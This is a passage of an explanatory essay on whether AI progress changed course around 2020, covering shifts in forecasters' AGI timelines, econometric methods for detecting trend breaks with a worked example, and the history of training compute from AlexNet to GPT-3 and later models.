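| Spring 2022 | 2042, then 2036 | 2057 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | – |
| Spring 2023 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2027 | – |
| April 2026 | – | 2032 |
| December 2026 | – | 2030 |

The forecast on the easier question is the best evidence that forecasters recognized the change in 2020. It fell by 18 years between early 2020 and August of that year, as GPT-3 came out and people began to try it. But by October 2021 it had risen by 15 years. The Decoder counted only about 20 forecasters on the question at the start, so a few enthusiasts could have moved the forecast a long way.

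The lasting drop in the forecast date for general AI came in 2022. The date moved six years earlier in the spring, after a run of new research papers, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts it at 2028 on 31 October. ChatGPT came out a month later, but by the following spring the forecast had moved only about two more years, so ChatGPT cannot explain most of the change. Some of the change may have come from new forecasters rather than changed minds. The number of forecasters grew by about a quarter in a single month that spring, and the newcomers may have expected general AI sooner than the existing forecasters.

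The forecast on the harder question changed most between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when it moved 26 years earlier. Those dates are too far apart to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of earlier developments. Since then the forecast has stayed between 2030 and 2032, even though new models have appeared every few months.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, is the best-documented case of one person changing her mind. In September 2020 she published a report on when AI would become transformative, meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is known as "Bio Anchors" because it uses biology to guess how much training compute such an AI would need. One guess is based on the amount of computation in a human brain, and another on the total computation in animal brains over the course of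 evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra gave each guess a weight, then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, to forecast when a developer could afford the training run. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she called this date a proxy and said transformative AI might arrive before or after it.

According to Epoch AI, the model's median was 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra rounds this to about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. By 2022 she had moved the median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2036 at 35%.

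She finished most of the work on the report in July 2020, after GPT-3's release, so the later date already reflected it. She described the changes that followed as fairly gradual. The most important was that she lowered her bar for what AI would need to do. She now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it could then speed up its own development. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Neither change was a reaction to a new model. The continued success of larger models changed her view only modestly, since in 2020 she had already given an 80% chance that existing methods would work if developers scaled them up far enough.

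Cotra's case shows a limit of all these series. Forecasters revise when events differ from what they expected, so those who expected GPT-3 had little reason to revise. A large revision is evidence of surprise, which may be due as much to the earlier forecast as to the event.

### Steinhardt's contest

Cotra also gave some weight to benchmarks on which AI had progressed faster than forecasters predicted. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley had set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI would reach by 30 June 2022.

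| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for high-school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. They had not expected AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. AI did worse than they expected on the fourth benchmark, so they didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

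The forecasters' miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because the record result came out on the day the contest closed. The prizes were also small, and the platform limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid an experienced group, Samotsvety, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

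These forecasters made their predictions more than a year after GPT-3, on tests where progress came mostly from language models, and they were paid to be right. Whatever people had recognised in 2020 had not yet given them a good sense of how fast such models would improve. They did learn something from the miss. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following summer, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Hypermind crowd did less well. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result was within the crowd's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it.

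### The newest panels

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five expert groups' estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. It found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years, though the groups still disagree by decades and none seemed especially reliable.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that answered in April and May 2026. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms most top professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.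 In a survey of volunteers described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

The panel's views shifted only moderately between summer 2025 and spring 2026, a period that includes the late-2025 models. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, experts who answered both times moved up by 0.2 levels and superforecasters by 0.4. Single releases could still change opinion quickly. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that forecasts became more bullish when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 partway through a survey.

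Experts also kept underestimating some near-term results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier survey round, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

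### Different questions, different answers

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than several years of news. In the 2023 researcher survey, half the respondents estimated the years for fixed probabilities, while the other half estimated the probabilities for fixed years. The first group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 69 years later, in 2116.

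This makes it risky to compare one group with another, but comparisons within a series are more reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved earlier under both wordings, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. The respondents may still be unrepresentative, since only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate for the 2016 survey.

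Small groups that followed AI closely moved first. Metaculus users reacted within months of GPT-3 and again in 2022, and the broad population of researchers had not visibly moved before 2023. But small groups did not all move early. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, some 30 superforecasters still had a median of 2060 for advanced AI, while the experts taking part said 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

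Even the 2023 revision may have lagged behind progress. ChatGPT improved only modestly on earlier models, so researchers may have been responding largely to abilities that had existed for a year or more.

### Were the early movers right for good reasons?

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, credits Cotra with foreseeing the boom in spending on computing power and with seeing that AI would improve roughly in step with it. Her main mistake was about algorithms, which she had warned was the part she had studied least. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. A thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years at the actual rate, compared with 5.4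 at hers. A later version of the model that uses the measured rates gives a median of 2030.

The sceptical reply is that people remember the forecasts that turned out well. Astral Codex Ten concedes that Cotra's highest and lowest guesses about the compute required cancelled out, which could be luck. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating this requirement was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. Broader records also look less favourable to the early movers. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that, of 16 numerical questions, 8 resolved towards faster or less safe progress than predicted and 8 in the other direction, a much more even split than MATH alone would suggest. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no better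 than people who expected it later.

Those who kept their long-range dates were sometimes right about the near future. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey and found its forecasts astonishingly accurate for some tasks. The survey's respondents had thought that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023.

It is also hard to call anyone right about human-level AI, because current forecasts disagree. Astral Codex Ten considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but it judges this against current opinion, which it puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s for AGI. The expert panel of spring 2026 had a median of 2050, close to Cotra's original figure, though for a differently defined event. The early movers' best claim to being right is about a narrower prediction. Some of them said in 2020 that larger models would keep getting better, when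 the next two years could have proved them wrong.

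## How is a change in a trend found and dated?

Measurements are a better guide than opinion to when progress itself changed. Economists have spent decades looking for breaks in growth and productivity. Their methods also apply to AI, as do their warnings that noise is easily mistaken for a break.

Let t be time in years and y the logarithm of some quantity, such as training compute. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line:

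y = a + b·t + error

Here a is the level at t = 0 and b is the growth rate. If y is a base-2 logarithm, it counts doublings, so b is the number of doublings a year and the doubling time is 12/b months. A trend break needs two lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + error

The new term is zero until the breakpoint τ and then equals the number of years since τ. The growth rate is b before τ and b + c after it. A second term, equal to 0 before τ and 1 afterwards, allows for a jump. Without it, a jump can look like a change in the growth rate.

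For a given τ, the best a, b and c minimize the squared error, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the lines. To estimate τ, the analyst repeats this fit for every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest squared error.

### Seven points by hand

Suppose some measure of AI has the values 1, 2, 4, 16, 32, 128 and 1,024 in years 0 to 6. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10.

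The best single line is y = −0.679 + 1.607t, which gives a doubling time of about 7.5 months. The points lie above or below it by 0.679, 0.071, −0.536, −0.143, −0.750, −0.357 and 1.036. The squares of these differences add up to 2.54. The table compares this fit with that of two joined lines, first for all seven points and then without the last one.

| Year of the break | Squared error, years 0 to 6 | Squared error, years 0 to 5 |
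|---|---|---|
| No break | 2.54 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.53 | – |

With all seven points, the best break is in year 4, when the growth rate rises from 1.26 to 2.46 doublings a year, so the doubling time falls from 9.5 to 4.9 months.

An analyst who did the same work a year earlier, without the last point, would have put the break in year 2, so one new measurement moves it by two years. Leaving out each of the other points in turn puts the break in year 3, 4 or 5. Year 1 is the only one of the five possible dates that never comes out best.

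### Is there a break at all?

Two lines can never fit worse than one, because c can be zero. The useful comparison is between the improvement in fit and the improvement that noise alone would produce. For a date chosen in advance, economists use the Chow test, which dates from 1960. Its statistic is:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ is the total squared error with one line, and S₂ is the total with two. There are n points, and the two-line equation has m coefficients, k of which the break adds. In the invented series, n is 7, m is 3 (a, b and c) and k is 1, so a break in year 4 gives F = (2.54 − 0.48) / (0.48 / 4), or about 17.2.

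If growth were steady and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 7.7 only 5% of the time and 17.2 only 1.4% of the time. Someone who had chosen year 4 before seeing the data, perhaps because an important model came out then, could reject the single line with some confidence.

But year 4 was chosen because it fitted best of the five dates searched. The probability that noise alone would make at least one of the five reach 17.2 could be as high as 5 × 1.4%, or 7%, so the evidence no longer meets the usual 5% standard.

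Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest test statistic over all candidate dates (Casini and Perron, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, 2018). It took until 1993 for Donald Andrews to work out, in general, how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012), the economist Bruce Hansen tests whether the seven coefficients of an equation for forecasting US GDP changed at some unknown date between 1960 and 2011. Under Andrews's theory, the statistic has to exceed 26.7 to be significant at the 1% level, compared with 18.5 for a date chosen in advance.

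The statistic came to 27. Andrews's theory gives a 0.8% probability of a value at least that large if there was no break, but it assumes a long record and explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout. When Hansen used simulation instead, the probability rose to 10.6%. About 200 quarterly observations were too few for the theoretical value to be reliable.

Such a simulation is called a bootstrap. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) describes a version in which the analyst fits the equation without a break and multiplies each error by a random number, such as +1 or −1. Adding these altered errors back to the fitted values produces an artificial series that resembles the real one but has no break. The analyst then searches this series for its best break and repeats the process, typically 400 or 1,000 times, to see how often noise alone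 produces a break as strong as the one in the real data. Boldea and Hall recommend using the bootstrap even when theoretical values are available.

They also warn that a test of a date chosen in advance may give a significant result because the trend changed at some other date. A Chow test of 2020 could therefore come out significant because growth sped up in 2024.

A series may also have more than one break. The standard procedure, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998, first tests for no breaks against some number of them, usually up to five. If that test rejects no breaks, the next tests one break against two, then two against three, until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence to about 5%. Each segment between breaks must contain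 a minimum share of the observations, commonly 15%. When the slope of a trend changes, it is safer to estimate all the break dates together. Casini and Perron note that estimating them one at a time, which works for many kinds of series, can give wrong dates in this case.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a different way to choose between one line and two:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + q·ln(n)

S is the squared error and q is the number of quantities estimated from the data. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with each added quantity, so a lower BIC is better. A single line has q = 2, and two joined lines have q = 4 because the breakpoint counts too. For the invented series, the BIC is −3.2 with one line and −11.0 with two.

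The BIC favours a break that the search-adjusted test did not support. It is derived for large samples, and using it with only seven points makes a break too easy to find. Two lines have the lower BIC whenever they reduce the squared error by more than 43%. If growth were steady, placing a break in a year chosen beforehand would still reduce the error that much about 16% of the time, and picking the best of five years would do so more often.

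### How precise is the date?

The search always returns a best date, even when there is no break. Plotting the squared error for each candidate date gives a first idea of how much to trust the result. A sharp V means that one date fits clearly better than the others. In the invented series, years 4 and 5 have almost the same error, at 0.48 and 0.53, so there is little reason to choose one over the other.

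Resampling gives a range for the date of the break. The analyst draws a new set of points at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and estimates the breakpoint again. After a thousand draws, the middle 90% of the estimates form a 90% range for the date. Leaving out one point at a time, as above, is a small-scale version of this, and it gave dates from year 2 to year 5. The basic method assumes that a break occurred and that the points are independent, but successive models from the same laboratory are not independent.

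The range can also be calculated by formula, but the formulas can disagree widely. Casini and Perron report that the most common one, Bai's, gives too narrow a range when the break is small. An alternative by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller is more reliable but can give a range as long as the whole record. In the GDP example, the best date was the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% range ran from spring 1979 to spring 1982, while Elliott and Müller's ran from spring 1981 to spring 2011 and did not include the best date. Hansen describes the squared-error curve as having no well-defined minimum, as one would expect if the break were weak or absent.

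### Testing the curve on new data

A curve with more coefficients will fit old data better even if it has captured only noise. A fairer test is to fit the curve to part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose the analyst has only years 0 to 5 of the invented series. A single line predicts a value of 268 for year 6. Two lines with a break in year 2, the best date at that point, predict 364. The actual value is 1,024, so both forecasts are far too low. The two-line forecast is closer, even though the analyst would abandon its break date a year later. Allowing for a rise in growth can therefore improve a forecast even when the date of the rise is wrong.

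Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on real models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which presents the method behind the ECI. They projected the trend in the best scores forward from the start of September 2024, and the projection slightly underestimated the following year's models. This is evidence that growth sped up, but the test wasn't blind, because they chose a cutoff just before the first reasoning models came out, knowing that this would be a hard test for the old trend.

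### A real case: American productivity

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applies these methods to labour productivity (output per hour of work) in US durable-goods factories. Many economists suspected that computers had recently raised growth and wanted to know when, a question similar to the one about AI.

The usual account of US labor productivity growth has two breaks. Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, date a slowdown in the whole US economy to around 1973 and a recovery to 1996 or 1997. They cite Hansen's study as strong evidence for the same two breaks in durable-goods manufacturing.

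The dates are less settled than this suggests. *US Labor Productivity*, an example in the documentation for the statistics package strucchange, uses Hansen's monthly data from March 1947 to April 2001. It predicts each month's productivity growth from the previous month's and looks for changes in that relationship. The best single break is in December 1981, but the best pair is July 1965 and April 1991. September 1973 appears only in the fit with five breaks. The BIC is −4,221 with no break, −4,220 with one and −4,213 with two, so it very slightly favours no break.

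Part of the disagreement may come from the rule about minimum segment length. Fifteen per cent of this record is about eight years, so the latest possible break would be in early 1993. A search under this rule could not find a recovery in 1996, however clear it was.

The date of the recovery also depended on when economists looked. In 1995 the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Productivity Trend* dated changes in the productivity of American businesses outside farming to late 1972, early 1982 and late 1990, and described the growth since 1990 as a new, steeper trend. A decade later, Jimeno and colleagues dated the speed-up six years after the 1990 change. The two studies used different data, so new observations may not explain the whole difference. But their dates agree closely for the slowdown of the early 1970s, which began at least 20 years before either study was published.

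Detecting a change as it happens is even harder. *A Unified Approach to Structural Change Tests* (Zeileis, 2005) describes monitoring tests, which treat an early period as stable and compare each new observation with it. In the strucchange example, the stable period is 1964 to 1979. The test signalled a change in August 1998 with one setting and in May 2000 with another. If growth did change in 1996, the test took roughly two to four years to detect it, even with monthly data.

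### What goes wrong with AI data

Hansen's series has 650 monthly observations, whereas the METR series that Ge and colleagues analysed has 15 record-setting models. Under the 15% rule, each side of a break would need at least three models. Only two date from before 2022, so the rule would exclude a break in 2020 before the search began. A break in the past few months has the same problem, because too few models come after it.

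Short, noisy records also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their own search method on artificial AI histories in which progress never sped up. They estimated a breakpoint in each history and counted a speed-up if the second slope was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. On average, they found a false speed-up in 38% of cases, and in up to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They consider the method useful for flagging a possible speed-up but not for proving one, and the same caution applies to the 2024 breakpoint they found in the real data.

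Most analyses of the AI frontier include only models that set a record when they came out, which makes the errors in the data dependent on each other. If one model gets a lucky score, the next few may be better but fail to beat that score, so they are left out. The trend then looks flat until a model breaks the record, when it looks steep. Both the Chow test and basic resampling assume that errors are independent.

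Record scores can rise simply because companies release models more often. Suppose that scores vary randomly around a fixed average. The best of 4 models will be about 1.0 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. So if companies go from 4 releases a year to 16, the record rises even though the typical model is no better. More frequent releases also mean that most of the data points come from recent years, so the fitted lines depend mainly on those years.

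A change of tests can also produce a breakpoint, and Lewis suspects this partly explains the one in 2024. One way to check is to fit trends to the old and new tests separately, where both cover the same models.

A two-line equation also gives a single date to a smooth speed-up that has none. Suppose the growth rate rises by one doubling a year each year, so that the logarithms are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. A break in year 3 reduces the squared error from 21.0 to 1.6 and gives an F of 48, which is significant even after allowing for the search. Year 3 is the best date only because it is the middle of the record. With two more years of the same growth, the best date would move to year 4, so the problem of the moving knee also occurs on a log scale.

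The remedy is to compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve, y = a + b·t + c·t², as well as with a single line. The curve fits the smooth series exactly. On the original seven points, its squared error is 0.52, close to the best two-line fit's 0.48. The curve has no breakpoint to estimate, and its BIC is lower, −12.3 against −11.0. By that measure, the series that seemed to break in year 4 is better described as speeding up gradually, with no turning point.

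## Did spending on computing power change course in 2020?

Researchers have estimated training compute for hundreds of models, some from the 1950s, so there are enough data from before and after 2020 to check whether the trend changed. Growth in training compute sped up sharply once, between about 2010 and 2012. The main studies find no speed-up in 2020, and the only change they date to that year is a slowdown among the largest language models.

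### Two histories of training compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published two years before GPT-3, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems, all of which used a lot for their time. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months.

OpenAI later added older systems, going back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Their compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that pace. OpenAI therefore dated the modern era to 2012. It thought the growth rates probably depended on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to pay for larger experiments.

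Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled a larger set of 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, mainly choosing ones with many citations, record results or historical importance. They also divided the timeline differently.

| Study | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | 10 papers added | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.4 months |
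| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

They started the second era in 2010 because by then laboratories were training large models on graphics processors (GPUs), several deep neural networks had beaten older methods, and speech-recognition researchers were turning to deep learning. Starting the era in 2012 instead barely changes the estimated doubling time across all models, from 5.6 months to 5.7.

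The 2015 date comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, and the expensive corporate projects that followed it, which used about 100 times more compute than ordinary models of the time. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their selection. They were not confident that large and ordinary models were distinct groups. When they looked only at models that set a record for compute, leaving out two AlphaGo versions, compute doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and every 7.5 months afterwards. So 2015 looks more like a jump in compute than a change in its growth rate.

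The two studies' doubling times since 2012 differ mainly because they cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. Adding the years up to February 2022 raised it to 5.7 months. Growth may have slowed after 2017, but they preferred the explanation that OpenAI had fitted one line through two groups of models, and that the very large projects, which appeared near the end of its period, made the line steeper.

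OpenAI's trend had failed as a forecast by early 2021. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute.

### AlexNet and the case for 2012

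In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each picture. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, missed the right answer on 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winners' error rates had been about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. At that pace, an improvement as large as AlexNet's would have taken more than four years, although this estimate relies on only two contests.

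Other researchers copied the method quickly. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, and almost all did in 2013.

AlexNet also showed what GPUs could do. Manufacturers had designed these chips to draw video-game graphics, which involves doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two consumer cards for between five and six days. Each card could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumes that it reached a third of that in practice. Over 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the total is:

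2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much computing power. Developers reached that scale by connecting more and better chips. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, and large runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, developers found better ways to divide the work among chips, and Google's own AI chips added more speed.

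The case for 2012 is that AlexNet made a measurable jump in ability and gave laboratories a reason to buy more hardware. The objection is that little about it was new. Sevilla and colleagues list networks at least as large from the early 2000s, networks about as deep from 2010, and image-recognition networks trained on GPUs from 2006. AlexNet also wasn't the largest training run of 2012, as Epoch AI lists another vision model from July of that year that used about a quarter more compute.

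These objections move the start of fast growth back by a couple of years at most. The compute data do not show whether growth sped up in 2010 or 2012, but the doubling time fell from nearly two years to about six months around then. No later change in the record is comparable.

### Breaks since 2010

A break in 2020 would fall within this fast-growing period. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers data up to May 2024, compared a single exponential trend with trends that could change slope or jump. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose the date of each break and resampling to see how often a trend with a break fitted better.

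| Models | Break | Range for its date | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | None reliably better than a single trend | – | 4.1-fold from 2010 |
| Ten largest at any time | Slowdown in January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 | 4.2-fold after the break |
| Ten largest language models | Slowdown in June 2020 | April 2019 to December 2021 | 5.0-fold after the break |

The compute used by notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth slowed almost exactly when GPT-3 was released. A trend with a break fitted better than one without in 98% of the resampled data sets. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small and were catching up. By about mid-2020 the largest ones used as much compute as the largest AI models of any kind, and from then on they grew at roughly the same pace as other frontier models.

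The slowdown of 2018 is less certain, because its date and size depend on a few unusual models. The analysts left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to play practice games. Including them lowers the estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI could not rule out a speed-up in the growth of computing power, but its data give no particular reason to place one in 2020. The computing power used to train notable models grew 3.2-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, compared with 4.1-fold a year over the whole period to May 2024, which might suggest a speed-up around 2020. But when Epoch AI let the growth rate change once, the best date for the change was December 2018, with a range from 2013 to 2023, and a single trend still did better in most of the resampled data sets.

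The newest figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. The calculation starts in 2020, but that does not mean anything changed that year. Training compute for the largest models of any kind grew 6.9-fold a year in the decade before GPT-3.

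The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If the growth rates of cost and compute apply to the same models, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, and larger budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute on a log scale.

### How large was GPT-3's lead?

Even without a trend break, GPT-3 could have been a jump. The table compares it with earlier large runs, using Epoch AI's estimates.

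| Model | Date | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | Translates | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 47 times as much |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Writes text | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 160 times as much |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | Performs language tasks | 3.3 × 10²² | 9 times as much |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | Plays *StarCraft II* | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 times as much |
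| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | December 2019 | Plays *Dota 2* | 6.7 × 10²² | 4.6 times as much |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Chats | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 times as much |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | Writes text | 1.6 × 10²² | 19 times as much |

GPT-3 used far more compute than GPT-2. But OpenAI had already used more than a fifth as much compute as GPT-3 on a program that played a video game, and Google had used a third as much on its chatbot Meena. Because Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, comparing parameter counts makes GPT-3's lead over other language models look much larger than comparing compute does.

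GPT-3 came out about seven months after AlphaStar. If the largest runs had kept growing at the earlier rate of 6.9-fold a year, the record in May 2020 would have been:

1.1 × 10²³ × 6.9^0.58 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 used an estimated 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly below this. At the slower rate of 4.2-fold a year, GPT-3 was less than two months ahead of the trend. AlphaStar may itself have been unusually large, so I also compared GPT-3 with older models. Starting from the record of May 2018, an image-recognition model with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the slower rate puts GPT-3 about five months ahead. Starting from GNMT in 2016, the same rate gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time of GPT-3, four times what GPT-3 used. None of these comparisons shows a lead close to the several years that a jump would require.

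Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives even its most reliable estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. GPT-3's lead over AlphaStar and Meena is no bigger than that, so the three training runs may have been closer in size, or further apart, than they appear.

The estimates for AlphaGo Zero are a larger problem because they differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's 2018 figures imply that training it took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the basis for the claim that GPT-3 used only about twice as much as a program from 2017. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* also lists AlphaGo Zero as one of the first two models above 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

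How much the compute record grew in the late 2010s depends on which estimate is right. With the high estimate, the record barely moved between 2017 and GPT-3, as Lyzhov found. With the low one, it rose by only a third between September 2016 and early September 2019, then 36-fold in the next eight months. That surge is the best evidence in the compute data for a change around 2020. But it began in autumn 2019, and four models raised the record in turn: Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, T5-11B, AlphaStar and GPT-3. GPT-3's increase over AlphaStar was smaller than AlphaStar's over T5-11B. Since growth had been slow for three years, the surge also looks more like a return to the earlier trend than a departure from it.

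GPT-3 was not unusually expensive either. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $4.6 million for GPT-3, $12 million for AlphaStar and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, though the uncertainty about AlphaGo Zero's compute may also affect its cost estimate. OpenAI stood out in 2020 for spending several million dollars on a single language model, when other companies had already spent comparable sums on game-playing programs.

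### What developers spent next

A change in belief in 2020 could still have raised spending later. But the projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 that Jones expected within months did not appear, at least as measured by training compute. In Epoch AI's data, no model used more compute than GPT-3 until AI21's Jurassic-1 in August 2021, more than 14 months later, and it used only about 20% more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 68 times as much as GPT-3. The first model to use more than 100 times as much was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, three and a half years after GPT-3. Large projects take time to plan and companies do not disclose all of them, but the delay was much longer than Jones expected.

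A steady trend would have predicted the later models better. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and assumed fourfold growth a year, which gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra's. It estimates that the models actually took 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The same rate roughly fits xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, or 4.2-fold growth a year.

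Training compute has become a less complete measure of spending since then. GPT-5 used less of it than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that this comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

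Overall growth in compute continued at about the same rate in 2020, but the use of the largest budgets changed. Before GPT-3, several of the biggest training runs were for systems that played games. Epoch AI finds that language models have made up most large-scale models since 2020. This supports the idea that GPT-3 influenced where developers put their compute.

### The transformer and the case for 2017

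Compute figures don't measure improvements in method. If a new design reaches the same loss with half the compute, a developer gains as much as from doubling the compute. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017, is the strongest candidate for a turning point in method, since GPT-3 and its successors all use it. It doesn't stand out in the compute record because training the first transformer took only 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, about a thousandth of the largest run at the time.

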